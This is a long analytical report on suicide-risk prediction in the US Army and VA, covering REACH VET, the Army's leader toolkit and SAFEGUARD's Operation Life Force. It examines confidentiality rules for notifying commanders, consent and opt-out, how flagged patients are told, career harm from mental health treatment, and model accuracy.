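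The panel rejected the idea that the leader should look for details of the attempt. Supporters of the idea thought that knowing the soldier's story would help the leader offer more suitable support. Others replied that company leaders are not qualified to collect, interpret or act on such information, and by the end only one expert favored the idea. The panel also thought leaders did not need to know the date of an attempt or how many there had been. The toolkit's timeline can show a leader both without the leader asking.

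The experts disagreed even about how useful it is to know about a past attempt when judging future risk. Four thought it was of no use at all, three thought it was extremely useful, and the rest fell in between. Seven thought the benefits of giving leaders personal risk data outweighed the drawbacks, and four thought the opposite.

Much of the argument was about how much control a commander has over suicide in the unit. The Army holds commanders accountable for what happens to their soldiers, and some panelists thought it unjust to do that while withholding useful data. Others called the commander's control a myth. One predicted that the data would cause "paranoia" and encourage leaders to transfer or discharge soldiers with problems instead of helping them. If commanders can do little to prevent a suicide, having more data mainly gives other people more reason to blame them afterward.

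The panel was also cautious about comparing units. A battalion may have more positive drug tests only because its commander tests more often. The panel considered a battalion the smallest unit for which such comparisons made sense. For suicides, it wanted figures for a whole division, which has at least 10,000 soldiers. The toolkit lets brigade leaders see monthly figures for much smaller units.

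Ramchand and Kelly warn that another group might have reached different conclusions and that nobody should call the recommendations evidence-based. The advice to consult a specialist also depends on having one available. The Army says it has assigned behavioral health officers to advise each command. But in a contract request reported by Peck (2026) in *Suicide prevention efforts at Fort Hood lack ‘professional expertise,’ Army says*, an Army corps admitted that its existing resources did not provide specialized expertise in suicide prevention.

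### When clinicians must tell a commander

Military clinicians have worked under a presumption of confidentiality since at least Department of Defense's *DoDI 6490.08* (2011). The current version is Department of Defense's *Command Notification Requirements to Dispel Stigmas in Providing Mental Health Care* (2023). It prohibits clinicians from telling a commander that a service member has voluntarily sought mental health care, unless the service member agrees or one of nine circumstances applies:

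- The provider believes there is a serious risk of self-harm.
- The provider believes there is a serious risk of harm to others.
- The provider believes there is a serious risk to a specific military mission.
- The person works with nuclear weapons or in another job that the military has already identified as especially sensitive.
- The person enters or leaves inpatient care for a mental health or substance use disorder.
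- An acute condition or its treatment impairs the person's ability to do assigned duties.
- The provider determines that the person needs treatment for a substance misuse disorder.
- The care results from an evaluation that a commander ordered.
- A senior medical official, at the level of a colonel or above, decides that the mission outweighs confidentiality in that case.

When one of these applies, the clinician has to notify the commander but should disclose as little as possible. That can still be a lot, because the minimum under the instruction generally includes the diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and any limits on duty.

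The instruction does not mention computed risk scores. A high score alone doesn't seem to meet the self-harm condition, which depends on what the provider believes about a particular person. Since most flags are false positives, a provider who treated every high score as a serious risk would usually be wrong. Still, the text leaves that judgment to each provider, so two clinicians might treat the same score differently. The Department of War (the Defense Department) could resolve this by adding a sentence that says a score alone is never sufficient grounds for notification.

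Even with such a sentence, a score could indirectly lead to the commander being notified. A clinician might call a flagged soldier, become worried during the conversation and write a safety plan. The instruction advises providers that if a patient's risk calls for an individual safety plan, the commander probably needs to know. The commander would then hear the clinician's conclusion, which is much better evidence than the score that prompted the call.

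The bigger gap is that the instruction covers disclosures by health care providers but does not clearly cover a score that a personnel office calculates from pay and police records. It also does not stop the toolkit from revealing that a soldier is getting care. The toolkit's privacy notice, U.S. Army's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2020), lists the date of a soldier's last psychotropic or opiate prescription among the records. A commander who saw a recent psychotropic prescription could guess that the soldier was getting mental health care, even if the clinician had to keep it confidential.

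The Army could reasonably reply that the toolkit shows only prescriptions that limit duty, as its officials told Army Times, and that clinicians must already report treatment that impairs a soldier's work. But an automatic data feed sends this information without a clinician first considering whether the treatment affects that particular soldier's job.

Commanders can also order a mental health evaluation. The Department of War's *Mental Health Evaluations of Service Members* (2026), which took effect in July, gives such an order the same status as any other military order. The grounds include fitness for duty, risk of harm, and significant changes in performance or behavior, but the list is not exhaustive, so it does not clearly rule out an order based on what a commander saw on a dashboard. The clinician then has to report back, because an evaluation ordered by a commander is one of the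 nine circumstances. A worried commander could therefore learn about a soldier's mental health when a clinician could not have volunteered the information.

The 2026 instruction forbids commanders from using evaluations to retaliate against whistleblowers. A commander can recommend care when safety or the mission doesn't require an order, but must make clear that the soldier is free to decline.

### Whether commanders should see a flag

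The case for command access is that commanders can do things clinicians can't. They assign duties and approve leave, and they or their sergeants see the soldier nearly every day. Lawrence said that many at-risk soldiers died within 90 to 120 days of moving to a new post, where they had no one to support them. A commander who knows about the risk can stop the move or choose the right person to help the soldier settle in. Many of the problems in the toolkit, such as debt or a pending divorce, also have practical remedies outside a clinic. A commander can help arrange financial counseling or give a soldier time off for a court date.

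Part of the case against sending flags to leaders is that they may not be equipped to respond well. Curley, Penix and colleagues, in *Development of the U.S. Army's suicide prevention leadership tool*, described the existing suicide prevention tools for Army leaders as limited and not empirically validated. Leaders may also get little help in deciding what to do. *After Years of Delays, Army Releases New Suicide Prevention Plan* (Military.com, 2023) describes a soldier who died 30 days after the Army sent him back to Kansas. His unit seemingly had no checklist for making sure he had the support he needed, and his parents said the Army took no meaningful steps to keep him safe.

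Several RAND panelists also worried about how access would change soldiers' and leaders' behavior. Soldiers who know that leaders can see their treatment may hide their problems, and busy leaders may spend time on a screen instead of with their soldiers. Many on the panel wondered whether the data would prevent more suicides if it went to behavioral health providers instead of leaders. Ramchand and Kelly recommended that the Army consider giving it to the providers, who would decide what a leader needs to know.

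Sending the flag to the clinician rather than the commander seems the better default. The clinician can ask the commander for lighter duties or a delayed transfer, ideally with the soldier's agreement, and keep the reason private. A commander who knows something the clinician doesn't, such as that the soldier's marriage ended last week, can pass it on without getting the soldier's file. The 2023 instruction already encourages commanders to share relevant information with clinicians, but it gives commanders no further access unless the service member agrees or one of the nine circumstances applies.

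If flags went only to clinicians, some soldiers would wait for a call while an overstretched clinic worked through its list, and a few might have got help sooner from a good commander. The argument for giving commanders access is therefore stronger where clinicians are scarce, although commanders there also have fewer experts to consult about what the data mean.

### Keeping a score within care

The toolkit's security measures include encryption, access cards and background checks for users. These help keep unauthorized people out, but they don't control what a commander does with the data. According to the 2020 privacy notice, the system helps commanders make "deliberate and informed personnel decisions", so using it to decide on an assignment would fit one of its stated purposes. The notice also allows the Army to disclose records to law enforcement and in some court and administrative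 proceedings.

To keep a clinical score within care, the Army could calculate it inside the medical system and send the names only to a coordinator, as VA does. The system could log each time someone opened a flagged soldier's record, and a reviewer outside the chain of command could check the log. The Army would also have to deal with indirect traces. If a clinic called in a flagged soldier, the visit might appear in the toolkit's count of upcoming appointments, and a commander could guess why.

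Hiding the score would do less good if commanders could see most of the records that went into it. They could form their own impression from the same debts, offenses and prescriptions, probably less accurately than the model. Vantage also lets users build their own tools, so restrictions on one dashboard might not apply to another. But under the Army's 2025 memo, a data steward has to approve AI data products that staff nominate for the platform, and could refuse any that combined clinical scores with personnel records.

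Technical barriers don't help once a clinician has properly told a commander something. The Marine Corps tracks the risk status of individual Marines in a system called CIRRAS. According to the Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, its users include immediate supervisors such as platoon commanders, and it can transfer risk information from one command to another. Semper Admin Portal's *Incident Playbooks* sets out the rules on notification by clinicians and includes a checklist that calls for the command to raise a Marine's risk level in CIRRAS immediately. A clinician's disclosure meant to get a Marine through a bad week could therefore affect how a new supervisor sees the Marine months later.

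To prevent this, a rule would have to bind the commander as well as the clinician. It could allow the commander to use the information only for the safety purpose that justified the disclosure, and bar its use in promotion, discipline and unrelated assignments. The 2023 instruction requires clinicians to limit what they disclose, but it is much weaker on commanders, who "should aim" to cooperate with clinicians without breaching confidentiality.

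Even a strict rule would be hard to enforce. A commander who has read that a soldier once attempted suicide can't forget it when choosing a squad leader, and may believe it made no difference. The soldier would have to prove that it did, probably without knowing what the commander had seen.

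## Notice and consent

Soldiers can't object to a commander's use of their records if they don't know what the commander has seen, and veterans can't object to being scored if the hospital doesn't tell them. Asking permission would address this, but it involves four separate requests: to use people's records to build a model, to score them with it, to contact them because of the score, and to show the score to others. Agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the rest. A veteran might be glad to contribute old records to research but not want a monthly estimate of their own suicide risk. A soldier might welcome a call from a nurse but be dismayed if a platoon sergeant heard about it.

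### Which permissions the programs ask for

| Program | Using records to build the model | Scoring | Contact | Showing the result to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask first, but veterans can decline help | Doesn't ask; VA staff see it |
| Army toolkit | Has no model | Doesn't ask before displaying records | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask; commanders see the records |
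| SAFEGUARD's online program | Didn't ask for the original model | Asks soldiers to join the trial, possibly after scoring them | Asks them to take part | Published descriptions don't cover this |

VA set up REACH VET through an internal memorandum in August 2016, according to GAO. VA did not need each patient's consent. HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, lets hospitals use patient records for treatment and for running and improving their services. The Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies' records about individuals, lets agency employees use the records they need for their jobs. Under HIPAA a patient can ask a hospital to restrict such uses, but the hospital can generally refuse, so a veteran who asks VA not to score them has no clear right to be left out.

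Research has stricter rules. Investigators normally need consent to study identifiable records, although an ethics board can waive it when the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. The rules protect only living people, so they did not cover the 6,360 veterans who had died by suicide and whose records mattered most to REACH VET's developers. SAFEGUARD's original models used the records of every soldier on active duty from 2004 to 2019, so no soldier could refuse.

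The Army's toolkit relies on public notice. Under the Privacy Act, the Army publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, describing which records it collects and who may see them. The public can comment, but soldiers can't opt out, and few are likely to read the notice. HIPAA also allows disclosures to military commanders for mission purposes without the soldier's authorization.

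Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) reports that VA stresses the outreach is voluntary. A veteran can turn down an appointment or a change in treatment, but usually only after the clinician has called. VA makes a similar point about a tool it was developing to search clinicians' notes for a sensitive personal fact. It had considered asking all patients directly but feared the question would worry them, and it noted that any mention in the notes "came voluntarily from the patient". But a patient who agreed to tell a doctor something may never have imagined that software would later search for it.

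According to MedPath, soldiers in SAFEGUARD's online program, Operation Life Force, must consent before researchers can combine their existing records with their survey answers. But Nassif and colleagues describe a model that runs every day on the military health system's data platform to avoid delaying recruitment. If the model scores soldiers before they consent, researchers are asking permission only to use a score they have already produced.

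### What VA tells the veterans it flags

In REACH VET's early years, its model flagged 313 patients at one large VA health care system. Providers considered extra services for all of them and reached out to 207 (66%). They documented telling 22 veterans about their high statistical risk, which is 7% of those flagged and about 11% of those they reached out to.

The 7% figure counts only the veterans whose providers recorded telling them about the flag, though people sometimes repeat it as the share who were told. Staff at the facility acknowledged that some providers might have told veterans without recording it. Others might not have known how to explain statistical risk, or might have thought that hearing about it would harm the patient. VA recommends that clinicians tell veterans about the flag unless there is a clinical reason not to, but doesn't require it.

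VA has since given clinicians more guidance, although its wording varies. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *REACH VET* (2018), a set of slides about the program, mentions a training video on how to talk to patients and tells providers to inform veterans that they "may benefit from enhanced care". A script that VA gave clinicians was more direct, explaining that the program looks for people at risk of hospitalization or of death from illness or suicide, and that the veteran's records showed an elevated risk of these outcomes. The clinician would then ask how the veteran was doing and offer to discuss more support.

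The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-REACH VET UPDATES Install Guide* (2023) contains a template for the notes that staff write after each step. Providers can record that they told the veteran about a "high statistical risk for suicide and other adverse outcomes". The coordinator's part instead describes a veteran who "might benefit from enhanced treatment". Matthew Miller, VA's suicide prevention director, described to Government Executive a conversation opening that also mentions suicide outright, after which the clinician asks what the veteran thinks would help.

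The wording "may benefit" is gentler than "high risk of suicide," but the model doesn't estimate benefit, and the phrase leaves out the suicide risk that it does estimate. "High risk of suicide" is more accurate but could badly mislead a veteran who isn't also given a number. In 2018, about one in 1,850 flagged veterans died by suicide within 30 days. A clinician could explain that the risk is much higher than average but that nearly everyone with such a score will still be alive next month.

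Miller told MDedge that veterans' responses to the call range from thanks to "Leave me alone!" (*How AI is helping prevent suicide in veterans*). David Shulkin, who led VA when the program began, told Government Executive that providers had passed on stories of veterans amazed that VA had called at the worst time of their lives. Such stories show a call can be welcome, but people are more likely to pass them on than stories of awkward calls.

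The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could find out how often clinicians tell veterans about the flag. Its *VA-REACH Install Guide* (2017) lists "statistical risk discussed" as an item that staff can record, separately from a discussion of clinical risk. But the program's main performance measures cover only whether staff accept a case, review the veteran's care and attempt outreach. An outreach rate of 99% therefore doesn't show how many flagged veterans know why the clinician called.

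Even perfect compliance would leave most scored people uninformed, because the model scores about 6 million patients a month and flags one in 1,000. The rest have no reason to expect a conversation about the model. Veterans flagged repeatedly may not hear about each flag.

### What patients think about these models

VA researchers tested three explanations of REACH VET with patients in a VA psychiatric ward. They handed out 188 anonymous questionnaires and got 102 back. The first explanation was VA's own script. The second called the flag a screening result and explained that it doesn't apply to the person in the vast majority of cases. The third listed the entries in the veteran's records that contributed to the flag and asked for the veteran's ideas about lowering the risk.

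At least 69% of veterans rated each version as somewhat or very caring. The third was the favorite of 42%, compared with 29% for the first and 28% for the second, though the difference could be due to chance. The second was the only version to explain how often flags are wrong, but veterans understood it less well than the third. Some who preferred the second thought it would be less alarming.

The researchers also asked how the veterans would feel after such a conversation. Of the 90 who answered, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless and seven agreed. That is reassuring for most patients, but VA flagged an average of about 1,860 new veterans a month between 2017 and mid-2021. If seven in 90 of them felt hopeless after a call, that would be about 145 people a month. The true number could be higher or lower, because the veterans in the survey were imagining the version of the conversation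 they liked best and were already in a hospital with staff nearby.

Other patients have been more worried about privacy. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* cites earlier focus groups and a survey of 1,357 members of a large health system. Participants supported using their data in principle, but wanted only clinicians they trusted to see the results. They also worried about stigma and strain on their relationships with those clinicians.

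*Patient expectations* draws on phone interviews in 2020 with 62 of the 146 patients invited. They came from three health systems, two of which were piloting a suicide risk model. Forty-two reacted positively to the idea of such a model, 12 were ambivalent and eight were unsupportive. Supporters often saw little difference between a suicide model and one for cancer or heart disease. One patient, who had tried to get life insurance, feared that companies would use the information to deny people services.

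Thirteen patients volunteered that outreach could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. A second group of 13, which overlapped with the first by only one person, feared that a flag could lead to coercive treatment or legal trouble. Some in the second group had been through involuntary hospitalization or a police visit to check on them. One patient's first question was whether staff would let them go home.

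Patients in both pilots were not told about the model. At one site, clinicians saw a flag before an appointment, and at the other, case managers called people in the top 2.5% by predicted risk. The model was meant to fit into existing care at both sites, so clinicians asked about suicide without explaining what had prompted the question. The interviewers could therefore ask patients only about the conversation, not about how it felt to be flagged. Most patients in mental health care had expected the conversation and largely appreciated it.

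Veterans also seem comfortable with direct questions about suicide. In *Veteran Perspectives on Population-Based Suicide Risk Screening in VHA Primary Care* (2023), more than 90% of 868 veterans thought it appropriate for primary care staff to ask about suicidal thoughts, and about half favored asking at every visit. This is weaker evidence that veterans would accept being scored by a model. When staff ask, veterans know that someone is assessing their risk and can decide how much to reveal, but they have no such knowledge or choice when a model reads their records.

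Researchers have also asked younger patients about consent. For *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine patients and one caregiver at Johns Hopkins and an affiliated institute. They described to them a young person at an unrelated medical appointment who did not know that a model had flagged them. Patients saw a chance to start conversations earlier, but wanted respect for autonomy and informed consent, and feared that a clumsy introduction would discourage people from seeking care. Providers also worried about confidentiality and coercion. The sample was tiny and excluded adolescents from an earlier study who had reported suicidal thoughts or behavior, so it may have missed those with the most at stake.

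These studies suggest that most patients would accept a model whose results go to a clinician they trust. People who avoid mental health care may object most, but they were less likely to take part. None of the studies covered soldiers' views on a score their commander could see.

### How Operation Life Force describes itself to soldiers

Operation Life Force grew out of a VA group program for veterans at high risk of suicide. That program teaches skills from dialectical behavior therapy, which helps people manage intense emotions, and builds them into a suicide safety plan. Nassif and colleagues thought an explicit focus on suicide would put off active-duty soldiers, so they presented the therapy as training in mental toughness. Lessons on tolerating distress became "Relentlessness", and the safety plan became a "Mental Toughness Action Plan". SAFEGUARD's James Naifeh told Health.mil that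 the framing was meant to "minimize stigma".

The team registered the trial in June 2025 as NCT07050238. MedPath has an early copy of the registration, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Group-based, Skills Training for Increasing Mental Toughness* has a later one. Syfrah (2025) has a copy with updates through April 2026. The trial's description changed considerably across these copies.

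| | Early copy | Later copies |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions studied | Suicide attempt, resilience | Resilience, mental toughness |
| Eligible soldiers | Consenting soldiers at highest risk of a suicide attempt or death | Adult active-duty soldiers at Fort Hood who expect to stay for a year |
| What the algorithm predicts | Who will benefit most | Who will benefit most |
| Main outcome | Suicide attempts, including fatal ones | Risky or harmful behaviors, with suicidal behavior as a secondary outcome |

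These are copies on other websites, which can shorten or rearrange a registration, so the registry's own revision history would be better evidence of what changed and when. The changes could also have ordinary reasons. For example, harmful behaviors of all kinds are more common than suicide attempts, so a trial can detect an effect on them more easily. In February 2026, a month after the trial began, Nassif and colleagues still described suicidal behavior as the primary outcome.

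The claim about benefit is harder to defend. Nassif and colleagues acknowledge that the high-risk soldiers their model selects may not be the ones who benefit most. The later registration also lists finding out who benefits most as one of the trial's goals, so the researchers can't yet know the answer. Yet in May 2026, FindATrial's *Five-session group skills training to build mental toughness for active-duty Soldiers* repeated the claim that the algorithm helps identify those most likely to benefit.

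None of this shows that the researchers mislead soldiers. The consent form, which the copies don't include, may explain the selection plainly. Health.mil has described the program as one for soldiers with high predicted risk, so a soldier who looks up the program can learn this.

There is a good case for the "mental toughness" framing. The program teaches the skills it advertises, and most of the soldiers selected will never attempt suicide. Some would refuse a class with suicide in its name and miss useful training. Nassif and colleagues cite research in which linking psychological help to masculine values such as strength and responsibility made young men more willing to take part. The name also protects participants' privacy. If everyone on base knew the class was for soldiers at high risk of suicide, attending would reveal a soldier's score.

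The case against withholding the reason for selection is that most people would want to know it before agreeing. A soldier who hears only that an algorithm expects them to benefit may not think to ask whether the Army has a suicide risk score for them, who can see it or how long it will last. They also lose the chance to seek help on their own. This matters most for soldiers in the control group, who fill in surveys and receive only the usual care. If the consent process doesn't mention suicide risk, the researchers will have identified these soldiers as being at high risk without telling them.

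SAFEGUARD's skills class for new arrivals is more open about its purpose. FindATrial's *Life skills training for Soldiers at their first duty station* lists reducing suicidal behavior among the class's aims. Openness is easier here because selection for the class isn't based on risk, so attending reveals nothing about a soldier's score.

The team could keep the training's name and still be candid about how it selects soldiers. A consent form might explain that the program is for soldiers whose records suggest a higher chance of serious difficulties, including suicidal behavior, and that most people with such records never attempt suicide. Some soldiers would probably decline after reading that, but research rules normally require investigators to explain a study's purpose. An ethics board can let them omit part of this explanation only under strict conditions, and wanting more participants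 would not meet those conditions.

### Consent under military rank

A soldier may find it hard to tell an invitation from an order. The early registration describes recruiting soldiers during their first week on base, at mandatory training, and at group services after deployment. Nassif and colleagues report strong support from the base's commanding general. A program would struggle to operate without that support, but a new private who hears about it might reasonably wonder whether it is wise to refuse.

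Defense Department research rules address this problem by forbidding superiors to influence soldiers' decisions about joining a study or to attend recruitment sessions for their own subordinates. These rules help in a trial, but they don't apply when the Army adds a soldier's records to a dashboard as part of normal operations.

Refusing can reveal something too. If three soldiers in a company of 120 opt out of scoring and the commander finds out, the commander may suspect they have something to hide. A soldier who foresees this may agree to scoring to avoid attention. The clinic could keep the list of refusals from the commander, but this would ease the pressure to agree only if soldiers believed the list was kept private.

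Consent also covers the data collected, not just the training. Later copies of the Life Force registration list poor performance, military readiness and career plans among the outcomes. Soldiers have good reason to ask whether anyone outside the research team can link those answers to their names. Because rank makes refusal harder, a signature is weak evidence that a soldier freely agreed to these uses of the data. Strict limits on who can see it would protect soldiers who signed only because they felt they had to.

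### What opting out would cost

The interviews in *Patient expectations* give a rough idea of how many people might opt out. Eight of the 62 patients, or 13%, were unsupportive. In 2018, REACH VET flagged an average of 325 veterans a month who went on to attempt suicide or die by it within 30 days. If 13% of them had opted out, the model would have missed about 42 a month. If a further share, equal to that of the ambivalent patients, had also opted out, it would have missed about 105 a month in total.

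VA could partly make up for this by flagging the next veterans in the ranking, although their risk would be somewhat lower. But the losses could be larger than these figures, because the people most likely to opt out may include many whom REACH VET's model would otherwise flag. Some patients who feared coercion had been hospitalized against their will, and the model takes psychiatric hospital stays into account.

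Requiring people to opt in would exclude many more of them, because many never answer letters. The ward survey and the two studies of outpatients had response rates between 43% and 54%. Agreeing to an interview is different from signing a consent form, but if only half of VA's patients returned one, REACH VET might find only half as many of the veterans in danger. Most of the people it missed would not have objected to being scored.

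Opting out of model training, by contrast, reduces the data available to developers. If 13% of patients removed their records, and those patients resembled the rest, the developers would lose the records of about 830 of their 6,360 suicide deaths. Margins of error are proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so they would widen by only about 7%. The losses would be more serious for small groups, which have few cases to begin with.

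The bigger problem arises if those who leave differ from those who stay in ways the records don't show. Suppose veterans who distrust VA have a higher suicide risk than others with the same diagnoses and prescriptions. If they withdraw from training but VA still scores them, the model will underestimate their risk. If they withdraw from both training and scoring, the model can still work well for the remaining veterans, but it won't help those who left. An institution that offers only a single opt-out from everything would lose useful training data from people who object only to phone calls.

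### Notice and the right to decline contact

A middle course would be to tell everyone about the scoring and let them decline contact. When veterans enroll and once a year afterward, VA could explain in plain language what the model predicts, which records it uses and who sees the result. Veterans could then choose to hear from their own clinician, to get a letter instead of a call, or to opt out of any contact prompted by a score. They have to be told and given this choice before they are flagged, because once a clinician has called, it is too late to decline the first call.

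With little change, REACH VET could let veterans decline outreach while still being scored. Clinicians already review a veteran's care before making contact, and the 2023 template lets them record that outreach would be clinically inappropriate. VA could add an entry for veterans who prefer no contact. The clinician would still look for missed appointments or unsuitable medication and could raise them at the next visit. Coverage would fall much less than if the same veterans opted out of scoring.

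This arrangement would do little for someone who objects to being scored at all, since VA would go on estimating their risk. Public notice might also make some patients more guarded with their doctors. A person who declines contact while well might want it in a crisis. An annual reminder would help, and clinicians could still override the preference if they had evidence other than the score that the person was in immediate danger.

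This seems a reasonable default for VA, where scoring leads to an offer of care and most patients appear willing to accept it. VA could add a full opt-out for those who object and see how many use it. If the number were as small as the interviews suggest, the opt-out would lead to few missed cases.

The same arrangement would do less for soldiers whose commanders use the toolkit. A soldier could decline a conversation, but the commander would already have seen the soldier's debts, offenses and prescriptions. The fourth permission, over who sees the information, matters most to that soldier, and the Army's current rules don't provide for it.

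## Stigma, career harm and concealment

Soldiers who worry about who can see their records are often worried about their careers. Researchers have studied how often mental health treatment leads to career harm, but no published study appears to have measured how often a model's flag does. *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans* (2025), a review, included 32 studies, all of which assessed or predicted suicide-related outcomes. Its criteria would have excluded a study of how being flagged affected soldiers.

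The closest evidence comes from service members who went to a military mental health clinic. The comparison with flagged soldiers is imperfect because most of these service members sought help for an existing problem, while a model can flag someone who feels well.

### Careers after mental health treatment

Harm to a career often starts with a clinician's recommendation. A military clinician may advise the command to withdraw a patient's access to weapons or to stop them from flying or deploying. In more serious cases, the clinician recommends discharge. Researchers call all of these recommendations "career-affecting", although a restriction may last only a few weeks and can help keep the patient safe.

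*Outpatient Mental Health Treatment Utilization and Military Career Impact* (Ghahramanlou-Holloway, LaCroix and colleagues, 2018) reported such recommendations for 17 of 38 Marines, or 45%. Earlier studies had found lower rates: 6% of Air Force patients in 2002, 19% of Army patients in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, and 29% of Air Force patients in 2010. The studies covered different services and settings, and the Marine sample was tiny, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that treatment became riskier for careers over time.

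A recommendation may have no lasting effect, so discharges are a better measure of harm. Ghahramanlou-Holloway, Koss and colleagues (2019), in *Retrospective and Prospective Examination of Outpatient Mental Health*, compared 332 Air Force patients with 1,147 airmen of similar rank, seniority and occupation who had not sought treatment. Among the patients, 16% went before a medical evaluation board, which considers whether someone is fit to keep serving, compared with 6% of the others. The discharge rates were 24% and 15%, and most of the discharges were honorable. The paper describes patients as "three times" and "nearly twice" as likely to have these outcomes, which fits the odds ratios, but the ratios of the percentages are smaller, at about 2.7 and 1.6.

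The Marine study found a larger gap. By August 2014, 95% of 40 Marines treated in 2009 or 2010 had left the service, compared with 63% of 138 similar Marines who were not treated. The treated Marines were no more likely to leave involuntarily, but the researchers counted some departures as voluntary that may not have felt voluntary, such as leaving with disability severance pay or to avoid a court-martial. Treated Marines were also more likely to have faced legal action (45% against 24%), though this did not fully explain why more of them left.

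Neither study shows that treatment ended anyone's career. Both matched people by rank and job but not by how ill they were, and a Marine with severe depression might have left the service even without seeing a clinician. In another study that Ghahramanlou-Holloway and colleagues cite, deployed service members treated for mental disorders left early at twice the rate of those treated for noncombat injuries. This comparison makes it less likely that medical treatment of any kind explains the difference, but it doesn't separate the effects of illness from those of stigma.

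Psychiatric hospital stays are more serious. Nassif and colleagues say that many service members leave the military within a year of one. In an older Army study, 17% of soldiers hospitalized for mental disorders were later discharged from the Army for misconduct or other legal problems. They made up a quarter of the hospitalized soldiers who left, which implies that about two-thirds of the whole group left.

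Mental health treatment seems to pose much less risk to security clearances. *Barriers to Care Career Concerns* (2020), a guide for military clinicians from the Psychological Health Center of Excellence, gives a negative outcome rate of 0.002%, or one in 50,000, among people who disclosed mental health treatment on the clearance form. Mental health accounts for less than 0.2% of clearance denials and revocations, and the Air Force patients were no more likely than other airmen to have their clearance level change. These figures leave out people who avoided treatment, or a job that needed a clearance, because they expected trouble.

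There is less evidence on promotion. The Marine study matched people by rank but did not track later promotions. A missed promotion is also hard to trace to a medical record, since many candidates are passed over for other reasons.

The evidence on treatment by peers is mostly anecdotal. Nassif and colleagues mention patients whom other service members shunned after a hospital stay. Writing for the Military Law Task Force, which advises service members, Kathleen Gilberd describes a command at Camp Pendleton that made its members carry a slip attached to a teddy bear to and from mental health appointments. The command stopped after Navy Times publicized the practice.

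It is unclear how much of this would apply to soldiers flagged by a model. The Defense Department's retention standards, as quoted by the GI Rights Hotline, concern medical conditions, such as those that need more than a year of treatment that isn't routinely available on deployment. A risk score is not a diagnosis, so a healthy soldier with a high score should have little to fear from a medical board. But the flag could lead to an appointment, a diagnosis and a prescription, which may affect whether the soldier can deploy or stay in the Army.

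Even a small effect of flagging on discharge would matter when a model flags many people. The discharge rates of treated and untreated airmen differed by nine percentage points. If being flagged raised a soldier's chance of discharge by a tenth of that, or 0.9 points, then for every 1,000 soldiers flagged, about nine more would be discharged. An institution needs to know the size of this effect to weigh harm against benefit when it sets a flagging threshold, but no one has measured it.

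### Fear of career harm

Many service members expect treatment to harm their careers. *Perceptions of Mental Health Confidentiality Policies and Practices in the U.S. Military* (Wong, Waymouth and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 RAND survey of 1,873 active-duty members. The table compares their fears with the measured results.

| Possible harm | Measured among people who got care | Feared in RAND's survey |
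|---|---|---|
| Duty restrictions, including on weapons access | 6% to 45% received a recommendation for restrictions or discharge | No separate figure |
| Being unable to deploy | Included in the figure above | 61.0% |
| Harm to a security clearance | Air Force patients had no more changes in clearance level than other airmen | 59.8% |
| Missed promotion | No figure | 54.9% feared that promotion boards would get their information |
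| Medical evaluation board | 16%, against 6% of untreated airmen | No separate figure |
| Discharge | 24%, against 15% of untreated airmen | No separate figure |
| Rejection by peers | Anecdotes only | No separate figure |

Respondents worried about clearances almost as much as about deployment, although the measured risk to clearances is very low. Only 2.8% of the people RAND sampled gave usable responses, and those with symptoms or past treatment were probably more likely to take part, so the percentages don't describe the whole force. In earlier military samples, between 12% and 37% of people expressed concern about their careers. This concern seems to be most common among the people who most need care. In one well-known study, 50% of those who met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder expressed it, compared with 24% of those who did not.

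In one survey, 21% of service members who had used behavioral health services said that doing so had hurt their careers. Among Marines, the figure was 26%. Such reports can include harms that don't appear in personnel files, such as a commander's loss of confidence, but respondents may also blame treatment for setbacks that had other causes.

Some of the fear comes from misunderstanding the notification rules. In RAND's survey, 23.3% of respondents wrongly believed that clinicians must notify a commander whenever someone receives mental health care, and 31.7% wrongly believed that they must do so for any mental health prescription. But commanders can see some prescription information in the Army's toolkit, so soldiers are partly right about what a commander can find out.

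Nearly 90% of respondents said they would limit what they told a military mental health provider because of privacy concerns. 48.6% said they would delay or avoid treatment for thoughts of self-harm for fear of damaging their careers.

### What soldiers report and what their records predict

The Army asks every soldier about suicidal thoughts in an annual questionnaire, the Periodic Health Assessment, which usually leads to a visit with a health provider. In *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers using information available*, Naifeh, Edwards and colleagues (2025) used 1,042,796 of these assessments, completed by 452,473 soldiers between 2014 and 2019, to try to predict which soldiers would attempt suicide, fatally or not, within six months of an assessment.

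Mason (2025) reports in *USU Study Leverages Machine Learning to Improve Suicide Risk Detection in Soldiers* that 99.8% of soldiers denied having suicidal thoughts, and that these soldiers accounted for 95% of the suicide attempts over the next six months.

Naifeh and colleagues then built a series of models, adding more information at each step. They preferred a fairly simple one, a lasso regression that used medical, personnel and demographic records. Adding soldiers' scores on the military's entrance test, or social data about where they had lived before joining, did not significantly improve its predictions.

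The team tested the model on data they had not used to build it. Its area under the curve was 0.794, which means that, given one random assessment that preceded an attempt and one that did not, the model would score the first higher about 79% of the time. The quarter of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for 69.5% of the attempts.

The model was also well calibrated, with predicted probabilities that differed from the observed rates by about one in 10,000 on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because all the probabilities are small when the outcome is rare. But it suggests that the scores can be used to estimate risk as well as to rank people.

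The questionnaire is more useful than the 95% figure suggests. The 0.2% of soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts accounted for about 5% of the attempts, or 25 times their share of all soldiers. The quarter of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for about 2.8 times their share. A soldier who reports suicidal thoughts is therefore at much higher risk than a typical soldier in that quarter, but very few do. Paine, Maggio and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Soldiers in the U.S. Army*, call these self-reports uninformative for predicting risk, which is reasonable for the Army as a whole but not for the few soldiers who disclose.

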